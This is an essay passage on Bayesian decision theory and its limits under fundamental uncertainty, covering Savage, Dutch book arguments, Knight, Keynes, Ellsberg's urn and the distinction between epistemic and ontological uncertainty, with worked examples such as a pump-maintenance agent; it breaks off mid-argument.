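# Fundamental Uncertainty and the Limits of Bayesian Decision Theory for Autonomous Agents

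## What Bayesian decision theory requires

Bayesian decision theory describes how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The agent lists the ways the world might be, gives each a probability, revises those probabilities as evidence arrives, and picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible results, weighted by probability. It is the standard theory of rational choice in economics, and much of statistics and artificial intelligence uses the same mathematics.

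Some economists and philosophers argue that the list of possibilities in the first step is often incomplete, because the agent has never conceived of some possibilities or because later choices and inventions will create them. Economists call this condition fundamental uncertainty. If these critics are right, the problem applies to artificial agents as well as people, since an autonomous machine also acts on some model of what can happen. How serious the objection is depends on what the theory requires of the list, and on whether the arguments for the theory still hold when the list is incomplete.

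### States, acts and consequences

The version of Bayesian decision theory in general use comes from Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, revised from the 1954 edition), which describes a decision problem in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that includes everything relevant to the decision. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Since the egg is either good or rotten, these three acts have six possible consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs destroyed. Tables that list the consequence of each act in each state have since become standard,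 as Johanna Thoma observes. Their states must be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one is true.

A utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants a consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual way to measure it. The worst consequence gets 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of anything in between is the chance of the best, with the worst as the alternative, that would leave the agent indifferent between the gamble and having that consequence for certain. For example, if someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

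That leaves the probabilities. The prior P(H) is the agent's probability for a hypothesis H before some piece of evidence E. The likelihood P(E | H) is the probability of that evidence if H is true. Bayes' rule combines them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the total probability of the evidence, summed over all the hypotheses on the list. Conditioning, or Bayesian updating, means adopting P(H | E) as the new probability of H once E has come in. The expected utility of an act a is then

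EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a(s))

where the sum runs over every state s, and a(s) is the consequence of the act in that state.

### A worn valve

Suppose a maintenance agent looks after a pump whose valve may be worn. Its prior for wear is 0.2. An alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if the valve is worn and 0.1 if it is sound. The costs (utilities with the sign reversed) are these:

| | Valve worn | Valve sound |
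|---|---|---|
| Run the pump | 100 | 0 |
| Stop the pump | 30 | 30 |

Before any alarm, running the pump has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 and stopping has a loss of 30, so the agent runs it. The probability of an alarm is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and a worn valve accounts for 0.18 of that. If the alarm sounds, the probability of wear therefore rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. Running then has an expected loss of about 69, so the agent should stop. If the alarm stays silent, the probability of wear falls to about 0.03. The agent should stop whenever the probability of wear exceeds 0.3, because the expected loss from running is then greater than 30.

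The agent could also have chosen a policy in advance. Savage treats a policy as a single act, and here there are four: always run (expected cost 20), always stop (30), stop only on an alarm (9.8), and stop only on silence (40.2). Choosing the policy with the lowest expected cost leads to the same behaviour as waiting to see whether the alarm sounds and then conditioning on the result. This equivalence depends on the agent having foreseen everything the alarm might do.

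### Why many hold it to be the standard

Savage started from preferences between acts, rather than assuming that people have probabilities in their heads, and laid down seven postulates for those preferences. The first requires a simple ordering, which means that the agent can compare any two acts, and that if it does not prefer f to g and does not prefer g to h, it does not prefer f to h. Several of the others come from what he called the sure-thing principle. If the maintenance agent would favour one plan on learning that the alarm had sounded, and would also favour it on learning that the alarm had not, it should favour that plan now. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) traces two formal postulates to this informal idea. One is separability, which says that consequences two acts share make no difference to the choice between them. The other says that the agent's ranking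 of consequences is the same in every state.

By Savage's representation theorem, an agent who satisfies all the postulates chooses as if it were maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution over the states and a single utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* caution that the derived probabilities need not be what the agent believes. They need not be accurate either, since the theorem guarantees only consistency. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Ken Binmore remarks that a roulette player who feels lucky may satisfy every axiom.

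Savage's postulates require infinitely many states, and preferences over arbitrary assignments of consequences to states, including acts that nobody could ever offer. Most importantly, they require all the states to be there from the start. Savage considered a cook who does not know whether an egg is rotten, or whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelet. He handled the second uncertainty by splitting each condition of the egg into two states, one for each answer, which makes four states in total. This method works for any question the agent can ask itself. Savage thought it was completely general, but an agent cannot split states according to a question that has never occurred to it.

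The Dutch book argument, or argument from sure-loss bets, is a shorter route to probability that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. In an example from Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent believes a sentence and its negation each to degree 0.51, so it will pay $1.02 for a pair of bets that together return exactly $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general theorem, that betting rates which break the probability axioms always allow some set of bets with a guaranteed loss, and its converse, that rates which obey the axioms never do (given suitable limits on the bets).

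A similar construction supports conditioning. Suppose the maintenance agent plans to raise its probability of wear only to 0.5 if the alarm sounds, though its present probabilities imply 0.69. A bookmaker sells the agent two tickets at prices the agent currently considers fair. The first costs 69.23 and pays 100 if the valve is worn, with a refund if the alarm doesn't sound. The second costs 5 and pays 19.23 if the alarm sounds. If the alarm doesn't sound, the agent gets its refund on the first ticket and loses the 5 it paid for the second. If the alarm sounds, the agent makes 14.23 on the second ticket, but it then values the first at only 50 and sells it back at that price, losing 19.23, so its net loss is again 5. If the planned probability is above 0.69, the bookmaker reverses the bets.

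An agent can avoid the loss by declining to bet, and Binmore wonders whether any financier has ever felt obliged to take one side or the other of every bet. An agent with inconsistent betting rates might also meet a foolish bookmaker and win for certain. The argument is better read as exposing a fault in the agent's opinions, because the agent regards each bet as fair although the combination loses in every case listed. The loss is guaranteed only if the list is complete. Talbott can call it guaranteed in his example of updating because the cases "exhaust all the logical possibilities". Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, points out that the theorems behind such arguments need non-trivial assumptions about which evidence the agent might acquire. If the alarm panel does something that is neither an alarm nor silence, the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit, and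 the argument does not establish what the agent should now believe.

(Evidence that is on the list with probability zero, such as one exact reading on a continuous gauge, is a different and more tractable problem. Bayes' rule then divides by zero, but Rescorla, in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, proves that a more general form of conditioning is the only rule that avoids a sure loss in many such cases.)

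Convergence answers a different objection, that priors are arbitrary. In the pump example, an alarm multiplies the odds of wear by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and a silence divides them by 9. After four independent alarms in a row, an agent whose prior for wear was 0.2 has a probability of 0.999, and one whose prior was 0.01 has 0.985. If the valve really is worn, the odds of wear grow in the long run by a factor of about 5.8 per reading, whatever the prior odds were. Savage proves more generally that, given enough observations that are independent and identically distributed under each hypothesis, an agent is almost certain to become nearly sure of the truth. He excludes hypotheses that predict exactly the same data, and those with a prior of zero, because no evidence can raise their probability. Binmore states the condition as a finite state space with positive probability on every state. Savage's proof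 also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

So each of the three arguments gives an agent good reasons to be a Bayesian about a list it already has, but no reason to think the list is complete.

### Small worlds and large worlds

Savage knew that no one could fully meet his theory's requirements. He contrasted the proverb "Look before you leap", which means choosing a complete policy in advance, as the maintenance agent did when it chose among its four policies, with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", which means leaving later problems for later. Taken to its limit, looking before leaping would mean considering every possible policy for the rest of one's life, against every unknown state of the world, and choosing one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because human beings can do nothing remotely like it, even for a picnic or a game of chess.

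Savage responded by giving the other proverb, about crossing a bridge when one comes to it, a limited role. He took it to mean isolating a problem so small that one can look before leaping within it. He called such a problem a small world, and admitted that he had no rule for isolating one and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience. A small world comes from a larger one by "neglecting some distinctions between states, not by ignoring some states outright". Each small-world state is therefore a set of states of the larger world, and together these sets include every state of the larger world.

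A consequence in a small world is an act with uncertain results in the larger world. Savage's example is a man called Jones, who can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. The value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and the value of either car depends on illness in the family and on inflation, though the small world treats all three options as sure things. Similarly, if we count a cracked casing as "valve sound", running a pump with a sound valve no longer costs 0 for certain. In Savage's account, a small world is fully satisfactory only if its probabilities and utilities match those of the grand world behind it, and checking that would require the grand world.

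Binmore goes much further, concluding that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds, and that Savage said as much. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore 2007), a small world is one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap, and a large world has some bridges that you cannot cross until you come to them. His later paper explains why this distinction should limit the theory. On his reading, Savage's agent begins with gut feelings rather than a prior. It asks what it would believe after every possible course of events, finds that the answers conflict, and revises them until they are consistent. Only then does it have a single prior from which all its later beliefs follow, and Bayes' rule merely saves it from having to remember them. Nobody can finish this work in a large world. Newton, for example, could not have been expected to explore the possibility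 that velocities near the speed of light do not add in the ordinary way.

Savage's text partly supports Binmore. Savage calls it ridiculous to try to plan a whole life at once, but his objection is that the task is too large, so a complete list of states could still exist and simply be too long to use. He then defends "look before you leap" as the proper subject of the theory. A less famous passage supports Binmore more strongly. Savage asks why one should not take the entire history of the universe as the world, once and for all, and replies that this description is vague and that the vagueness probably cannot be removed without spoiling its universality. Here he doubts whether the complete list exists. The blunter version of Savage has spread most widely. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, say he called it "ridiculous" to apply the theory where future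 states are unknowable. They use the distinction between small and large worlds to argue that many experiments on AI decision aids turn large-world problems into small ones in order to score whether users trusted the aid appropriately.

A Bayesian can accept nearly all of this and still use the theory. Every model that anyone has applied is a small world. The pump model has two states and two signals and leaves out nearly everything about the pump, yet it may still lead to the right act. This can hold even if its numbers are quite wrong. Stopping on an alarm remains the better choice until the rate of false alarms passes 0.52, more than five times the assumed value. Binmore thinks the theory is arguably as good a modelling tool as any other, and he doesn't object to statisticians using priors that have worked well in similar cases. He compares it to Euclid's geometry, which works well until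 someone applies it to triangles the size of a continent. He rejects the claim that Bayesian decision theory is the only rational way to decide in every situation.

I think this reply successfully defends using the theory, but it doesn't explain how an agent can tell when its model no longer works. The check on the false-alarm rate varied a number within the pump model. It could not have revealed a situation in which stopping the pump floods the building, because the table has no column for that situation.

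Bayesian decision theory can be applied only when an agent has a complete list of states, a single prior over them, and a fixed utility for every consequence. But the list may omit the true state. The evidence may not single out one prior, and in Daniel Ellsberg's urn problems most people make choices that no single prior can explain. The agent may also learn how much it values a consequence only once that consequence occurs.

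## Risk and unmeasurable uncertainty in Knight, Keynes and Ellsberg

In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each published a book denying that a person can assign a justified numerical probability to every uncertain event. Knight, at the State University of Iowa, wanted to explain why some businesses make a profit, while Keynes, at Cambridge, wanted to explain how evidence supports a conclusion. Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, restated their objection as a choice between bets on draws from an urn, which shows exactly where it conflicts with Savage's postulates.

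### Knight's three kinds of probability

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) sorts probabilities by how people arrive at them. An a priori probability is one we can calculate without any trials, such as the one in six chance that a perfect die lands on six. This requires cases that are alike in every respect except for factors that are really indeterminate. Nobody can calculate the chance that a building will burn down this way, so an insurer estimates a statistical probability by counting fires among many similar buildings. The estimate is only as good as the insurer's grouping of buildings, and two buildings in one group are never as alike as two throws of a die.

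Knight calls the remaining kind of probability an estimate. His example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer measures what he can and judges how the investment will turn out. He can't calculate the chance that this judgement is wrong, and there are too few similar decisions to infer it from how often they went wrong. In Knight's words, there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". The manufacturer will still have some idea of how likely he is to be right, and may even express it as a fraction, but Knight thinks treating that fraction as an objective probability is badly misleading.

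In his next chapter, Knight reserves the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, as with dice and fire insurance, and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. He admits that the boundary is gradual, because no two cases are perfectly alike and no decision is entirely unique. Someone could count how many past factory extensions had succeeded, and underwriters at Lloyd's would even insure businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation. A businessman's past decisions also form a loose group, so others can judge his record even when each decision was unlike the last.

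### Why risk leaves no profit

Knight distinguished risk from unmeasurable uncertainty to explain profit. An entrepreneur hires workers and rents land at fixed rates before selling the product. If everyone could foresee the selling price, competition would push costs and prices together until no profit remained. Knight starts with a society that has this foresight and asks how uncertainty changes it.

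Measurable risk changes almost nothing for a producer who can treat the losses as a regular cost. Knight borrows an example from the economist von Mangoldt, in which some of a champagne producer's bottles always burst. Suppose the producer fills 100,000 bottles at 9 francs each and one in ten bursts. The 900,000 francs are spread over about 90,000 surviving bottles, so each costs 10 francs, and competition brings the price down to that. If the bottles burst independently, the number lost will usually be within 200 of 10,000, so the producer can plan for the loss as for labour or glass. A producer with too few bottles to predict losses this well can get the same result by pooling losses with others, as insurance does.

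The manufacturer can't convert his decision into a fixed cost in this way. He keeps the difference between his price and his costs if he judges demand better than his rivals do, and bears the loss if he judges it worse. Knight argued that profit exists because this kind of uncertainty prevents competition from bringing prices all the way down to costs.

Knight writes that the difference between risk and uncertainty has no effect on conduct when a person faces only a single case. He imagines a man who knows that an urn contains red and black balls but not how many of each. If this man has to bet, he must act as though the colours were equally likely. Knight adds that an intelligent person would hardly treat a case with a known probability as wholly isolated unless a fortune or a life were at stake. But on isolated decisions, Knight is much closer to Savage than his reputation suggests.

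### Keynes on probabilities without numbers

Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) treats probability as a logical relation, the degree to which a body of evidence justifies believing a conclusion. Sometimes this degree can be expressed as a number, as with a fair die. In other cases, Keynes argues, we can say only that one conclusion is more probable than another, and in some we can't say even that. His example is whether to expect rain on a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Rain may then be neither more nor less likely than no rain, nor equally likely.

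This differs from a tie. If rain and no rain were equally probable, any small piece of extra evidence for one would make it the more probable, whereas two probabilities that can't be compared may remain so after a little more evidence arrives. Savage's first postulate rules out such cases because it requires the agent to be able to compare a bet on rain with the same bet against it.

Keynes also distinguished a probability from the weight of the evidence behind it. Suppose one urn contains black and white balls in equal numbers, and another contains them in an unknown proportion. Keynes puts the probability of drawing a white ball at 1/2 for both urns, but the evidence has more weight for the first. New evidence adds weight whether it raises or lowers the probability.

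A Bayesian can represent much of this. Suppose each urn holds 100 balls, and the agent starts by treating every possible number of white balls in the unknown urn as equally likely. It draws one white ball from each urn and puts it back. The probability of white on the next draw stays at 1/2 for the urn with known contents but rises to 0.67 for the unknown urn. Weight therefore appears in the Bayesian model as a probability's resistance to new evidence. It doesn't affect a single bet on the first ball, because expected utility depends only on the probability of white, which is 1/2 for both urns. Someone who would rather bet on the urn with known contents needs a reason that the Bayesian model doesn't supply.

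Sixteen years later, Keynes applied his doubts to investment in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article restating the ideas of his book of the previous year. By "uncertain" he means that there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability: "We simply do not know." His examples are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private owners of wealth in 1970. Roulette is not uncertain in this sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. He grants that people have to act despite uncertainty, and says they try to behave as though they had done the calculation, relying on conventions that can suddenly collapse.

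### The subjectivist reply

Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage answered that a probability is a person's degree of belief, which the person's choices reveal, so it doesn't require a class of similar cases. We can apply this to Keynes's example of the copper price by offering an investor a choice between two bets with the same prize. One wins if copper costs more in twenty years than it does today, and the other wins if a ticket drawn from a box of 100 is numbered 1 to 30. If the investor prefers the copper bet, we raise the number of winning tickets until the investor is indifferent. If that happens at 55 tickets, the investor's probability that copper will cost more is 0.55. The same procedure works for a war or a factory extension, however unusual. The subjectivist approach therefore makes risk and uncertainty indistinguishable, as the article *De Finetti on Uncertainty* observes.

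If the investor protests that this number is invented, a subjectivist can reply that decisions require one, at least implicitly. Suppose the manufacturer will gain 60 from enlarging his works if demand holds up and lose 40 if it doesn't. Enlarging has a positive expected gain only when the probability of good demand is above 0.4. Whichever he chooses, he acts as though he has judged whether the probability is above 0.4, even if he declines to name a figure. If his decisions as a whole fit no set of probabilities, he is open to the sure-loss bets described earlier. Knight and Keynes both accepted that people in business act on something resembling probabilities, and the subjectivist adds only that these should be consistent with one another.

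Milton Friedman concluded that Knight's distinction was not valid. He wrote in *Price Theory* that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". The economist John Kay quotes this passage in *Radical Uncertainty* and argues that modern portfolio theory and much of macroeconomics depend on the assumption. Friedman's claim concerns only how economists can describe behaviour, whereas Keynes objected that the numbers had no scientific basis, so both could be right about the same investor.

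Like Binmore, Kay objects to the betting argument because people can decline to bet. He adds that refusing is usually rational, partly because the person offering the bet probably knows more. This is a good objection to defining rationality by willingness to gamble. It is weaker in the manufacturer's case, because he must either enlarge his factory or leave it as it is. A better test of Friedman's claim would be a case where people do choose, but their choices don't fit any probabilities.

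### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg described a choice problem in "Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms" (1961). An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A participant bets on the color of one ball drawn at random, choosing first between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
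| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B and also prefer D to C. In both cases they take the bet whose chance of winning they know. Now suppose they have a single probability for each colour, written P(red), P(black) and P(yellow), and that they would rather have $100 than nothing. If they maximise expected utility, preferring A to B means that

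P(red) > P(black)

and preferring D to C means that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second inequality leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first, so no probabilities satisfy both. Risk aversion can't explain the choices either, because the bets have only two prizes and the argument works for any utility function that ranks $100 above $0.

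These choices violate Savage's separability postulate, which says that a consequence shared by two bets should not affect the choice between them. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, while C and D both pay $100. On the other colors, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Under the postulate, anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

Whether people are wrong to choose A and D is still disputed. One argument that they are wrong is that their preferences can lead to a sure loss. Someone with these preferences might pay $5 to exchange B for A and another $5 to exchange C for D. If she holds both B and C on the same draw, she will receive exactly $100 whichever colour comes up. After both exchanges she holds A and D, which together also pay exactly $100, so she is $10 worse off.

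Her defenders can reply that she would never make these exchanges if she considered everything she held. B and C together guarantee her $100. Exchanging B for A would leave her with A and C, which pay $200 on red, $100 on yellow and nothing on black. Someone who dislikes unknown chances would not make that exchange, let alone pay for it. The sure-loss argument works only if she values each bet separately and adds up the results, and a person who chooses A and D has no reason to accept that rule. But if she rejects it, she has to accept that a bet's value depends on which other bets she holds.

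Psychologists have offered explanations that make the preference look less reasonable. People may suspect that the experimenter has put in few black balls to make B lose, or few yellow balls to make C lose. But the urn's contents are the same for both choices, so the experimenter can't stack it against both bets. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky (1995) found that people avoid a bet with unclear odds when they compare it with one whose odds are clear, but not when they judge it alone. This suggests that the preference depends partly on how the experimenter presents the problem, and is less a settled view about how to treat weak evidence.

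But Ellsberg reported that several thoughtful people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices even after he had shown them the conflict with the postulates. This matters because the postulates get much of their authority from people's willingness to accept them on reflection. The choices also have a plausible rationale. The evidence doesn't favour any particular number of black balls between 0 and 60, so an agent can reasonably decline to act as though it did. Later theorists turned this rationale into decision rules such as maxmin expected utility, which ranks A above B and D above C by their worst possible chances of winning.

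### Missing probabilities and missing states

Ellsberg's subjects know that the ball will be red, black or yellow and lack only the probabilities, a situation called ambiguity. Economists often also call this "Knightian uncertainty", although Knight's readers disagree about whether he meant ambiguity.

LeRoy and Singell (1987) argue in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* that Knight shared the modern view that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities. By uncertainty, they say, he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse. This can happen through moral hazard, when insured people take less care, or adverse selection, when the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy. Kay calls this reading a rewriting of history, but it has support in Knight's book, both in the passage on single decisions and in his explanation of why businessmen can't insure their own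 judgement. Knight notes there that Lloyd's insured even very unusual events, so uniqueness alone can't be the obstacle. He also blames moral hazard, because an outsider can't observe or control how a businessman makes up his mind.

Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, allow that Knight may have accepted subjective probabilities, but they think the insurance reading is too narrow. They say Knight was concerned with an earlier difficulty, which arises when people don't know how to classify the possible outcomes. A businessman then has to work out what might happen before he can judge how likely it is. In the standard model of a used-car market, by contrast, sellers know better than buyers which cars are bad, but everyone agrees on what a bad car is. Langlois and Cosgel point to a sentence in which Knight says that profit would disappear if people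 knew all the alternative possibilities and could accurately ascertain the probability of each. He lists these as two conditions, so either could fail without the other.

That sentence is good evidence, but Langlois and Cosgel also rely on Knight's remark about "classifying instances", which supports them less well. Knight's instances are usually cases, such as buildings or throws of a die, not the possible outcomes of one case. The manufacturer may know that his new capacity will either sell its output or stand idle, and still have no similar factories to count. He then lacks a probability even though his list of outcomes is complete. Knight comes closest to describing a missing state elsewhere, in a discussion of how people differ in judgement and confidence. He says there, in a single sentence, that for completeness he should perhaps add "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by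 any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, put missing possibilities at the centre of Knight's theory. They argue from his book, drafts, notes and correspondence that he came to reject the idea that chance is only a name for our ignorance. They infer that entrepreneurs can't specify everything that might happen, because free choices keep changing what is possible. Knight does endorse real indeterminacy in his book, but he also finds it in the throw of a die, which has six known faces, so indeterminacy can't be what separates uncertainty from risk. The claim that the possibilities are unknowable is a reasonable extension of Knight, but it goes further than most of what he wrote.

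Keynes's examples from 1937 are mixed as well. Anyone can list the possible prices of copper in twenty years, but we lack a justified probability for each one. The obsolescence of a new invention is harder to classify. An investor in 1937 could ask whether a machine would be out of date by 1957, and "yes" and "no" would cover every possibility. That may be enough to decide whether to buy it. But someone deciding what to build in its place would need to know what the later invention was, and anyone who could describe that in detail would already have done much of the inventing. Keynes seems to have such cases in mind when he says we largely ignore future changes "about the actual character of which we know nothing".

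The subjectivist's box of tickets can't help with that decision. Comparing bets with tickets gives a probability for any event that someone can describe, but the investor can't compare tickets with a bet on a particular machine that nobody has thought of. Replacing the single probability with a range, as Ellsberg's urn might lead us to do, would still leave that machine off the list of possibilities.

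## Epistemic and ontological uncertainty

An investor in 1937 could have failed to list the machine that would make an invention obsolete. If an engineer had already built the machine without the investor hearing about it, the investor's uncertainty was epistemic, meaning that it came from ignorance of something already settled. Uncertainty is ontological when it concerns which kinds of things and possibilities there are or will be, including those nobody has created yet, such as a machine that nobody would think of until 1950.

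These terms can overlap, because "epistemic" describes where the uncertainty comes from and "ontological" describes what it is about. An investor who has never heard of the engineer's machine has uncertainty that is both epistemic and ontological, because the investor is ignorant of a settled fact and that fact is the existence of a new kind of thing. Uncertainty about when a radioactive atom will decay is neither, because the possible outcomes are known and, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing has yet settled when the decay will happen.

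### Three versions of the distinction

Lane and Maxfield (2005), in *Ontological uncertainty and innovation*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Truth uncertainty is about whether a proposition is true, semantic uncertainty is about what it means, and ontological uncertainty is about what kinds of entities the agent's world contains. In 1905, for example, someone might have doubted that an aeroplane would cross the English Channel within five years, and two people betting on it might have disagreed about whether a powered balloon would count. Neither doubt would have led them to think of airlines or air traffic controllers, which became part of the world only as people worked out what to do with aeroplanes. Lane and Maxfield say that most economists have studied only truth uncertainty, which is also the only kind that a probability over a fixed list of possibilities can express.

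Dequech (2000), in *Fundamental uncertainty and ambiguity*, asks instead whether the missing information exists. It does for Ellsberg's urn, since the experimenter could count the balls. Dequech uses "ambiguity" for cases like this, where the information is hidden but someone could know it. Under fundamental uncertainty, some relevant information doesn't exist when the agent has to decide, because it concerns a future that people have yet to create. An agent facing ambiguity may be able to get the missing information by waiting before it decides, and someone offering it a bet may already have that information. Neither is possible for information that will exist only after the decision.

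Dequech holds that people facing fundamental uncertainty still know something about the future. Contracts fix many future wages and prices, central banks limit financial panics, and shared conventions make people's behaviour easier to predict. An employer who can't foresee the next decade's inventions may still know next year's wage bill quite well. In *Uncertainty*, Dow (2016) draws nearly the same boundary as Dequech by asking whether anyone could remove the uncertainty even in principle. The economist Paul Davidson bases the boundary on ergodicity, a property of how averages behave over time.

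Dequech's account conflicts with Savage's on one point, because no act in Savage's theory can add a state. Dequech notes that even Truman Bewley's theory of innovation, which drops the requirement that people can compare every pair of acts, treats an innovation as a new option and keeps the list of states fixed. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle thought that some decisions change the list. Derbyshire (2026) says Shackle's theory concerns decisions that "destroy and radically remake the possibility space".

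Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, start from Savage's table of acts and states and ask what an agent could be unsure of. State uncertainty is about which state is the true one. Option uncertainty is about what an act would lead to in a given state, such as whether an umbrella that may have holes would keep its owner dry in the rain. Ethical uncertainty, which need not involve morality, is about how much to value a consequence. State space uncertainty is about whether the table includes every relevant state.

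Bradley and Drechsler also grade uncertainty by severity. It is mild if the agent has enough information for a precise judgement, and severe if the agent can make only an imprecise one. Ambiguity, for example, is severe state uncertainty. Their main thesis is that an agent can often exchange one kind of uncertainty for another, but only by making the uncertainty more severe. The owner of the umbrella could split "rain" into finer states that specify the wind, the angle of the rain and the holes in the umbrella, until each state determines whether the umbrella works. That removes the option uncertainty, but the owner now needs a probability for each finer state and may have almost no evidence on which to base it.

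### Four test cases

| Case | Is the outcome already settled? | Can people list the possibilities now? |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive decay | No | Yes |
| Undiscovered species | Yes | Only some of them |
| Invention | No | Only in vague terms |
| Market that reacts to forecasts | No, the forecast helps to settle it | Usually |

An atom of iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days, so the probability that it will decay in the next eight days is 1/2. This is chance in the world, and Savage's theory handles it easily. It is truth uncertainty for Lane and Maxfield, and mild state uncertainty for Bradley and Drechsler. But it causes trouble for Dequech's definition. If nothing yet settles when the atom will decay, then that information doesn't exist at the time of decision either, and nobody would call the atom a case of fundamental uncertainty. The absence of information can't be enough.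 Dequech needs his further condition, that people can't list the events that might occur. (Some interpretations of quantum mechanics say that hidden facts do settle the moment of decay. If so, the uncertainty is epistemic, but the probability is still 1/2 and every bet on the atom is worth the same.)

An undiscovered species already exists, so a biologist who finds it learns a settled fact, whether or not the biologist had imagined such a species. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, distinguish possibilities that a person never imagined from those that the person imagined and wrongly ruled out. A gambler at an American roulette wheel won't imagine its double zero if they know only the European wheel, which has a single zero. If they know both wheels but think this one is European, they have imagined the double zero and dismissed it. Nassim Taleb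 made the black swan famous as a symbol of the unexpected event, but Faulkner and colleagues point out that Europeans had long spoken of black swans as an impossibility before Dutch explorers found the birds in Western Australia. The Europeans had therefore imagined black swans and wrongly ruled them out.

Dequech's scheme does not cover a species that exists but that nobody has conceived of. The information is hidden, as with Ellsberg's urn, but the list of possibilities is incomplete, as with an invention. Lane and Maxfield, and Bradley and Drechsler, can group the species with the invention because they classify uncertainty by what the agent's list contains, not by whether the missing information exists.

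All three schemes treat an invention as the extreme case, though it isn't obvious in what sense the possibility of an invention doesn't exist beforehand. The laws of physics already allowed aeroplanes in 1800. But a strike by airline pilots could not have happened that year, whatever anyone had done, because there were no pilots, airlines or unions. A possibility that does not yet exist is best understood as one that depends on things, ideas or institutions that people have yet to create. If the world is described purely as arrangements of particles, all the arrangements were possible from the start, but nobody could use a list of them to decide anything about airlines.

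The market is a different kind of problem because a forecast can change the outcome it describes. Keynes compared investment to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. Each reader therefore has to guess what the others will guess. Davis (2017), in *The Continuing Relevance of Keynes's Philosophical Thinking*, argues that this feedback between individual beliefs and the market as a whole gives Keynes's uncertainty an ontological basis. Traders' expectations help to produce the future price, so it isn't a settled fact that they have failed to discover.

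But feedback alone doesn't make a price unpredictable. Suppose an analyst publishes a forecast f and the price then moves to 40 + 0.5f. A forecast of 60 is wrong because it leads to a price of 70, but a forecast of 80 is correct. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast and stays within fixed bounds. If the response jumps, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if the price falls to 50 after any forecast of 70 or more and rises to 90 after any lower one, every forecast will be wrong, even though both prices are on the analyst's list.

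The feedback instead violates Savage's requirement that the states be independent of the agent's acts. Bradley and Drechsler would say the analyst has option uncertainty, which they note is usually removed by redefining a state as a complete account of what would follow from each act. With three possible forecasts and four possible prices, the analyst then has 4³ = 64 states instead of 4 and needs a probability for each, but can observe the market's response to only one forecast. Redefining the states therefore makes the uncertainty more severe, as Bradley and Drechsler predict. The uncertainty becomes ontological only if traders might respond by creating something new, such as a kind of contract nobody has designed yet.

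### Arguments that nobody can list the future

Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. If we could work out today what we will first know tomorrow, he said, we would know it today. He thought this applied to any predictor, human or machine, that tries to predict its own future results.

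Popper's point about knowledge is persuasive, but people can list possibilities without knowing which one is true. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, physicists didn't know whether it would find the Higgs boson, yet they had listed both outcomes and could bet on them. Showing that such a list must be incomplete requires an argument about possibilities that nobody can describe.

John Kay and Mervyn King make such an argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), using the example of someone in the Stone Age who wants to state the probability that somebody will invent the wheel. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre told a similar story in *After Virtue* (1981).

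1. To give an event a probability, a person has to be able to describe it.
2. Anyone who can describe the wheel has already invented it.
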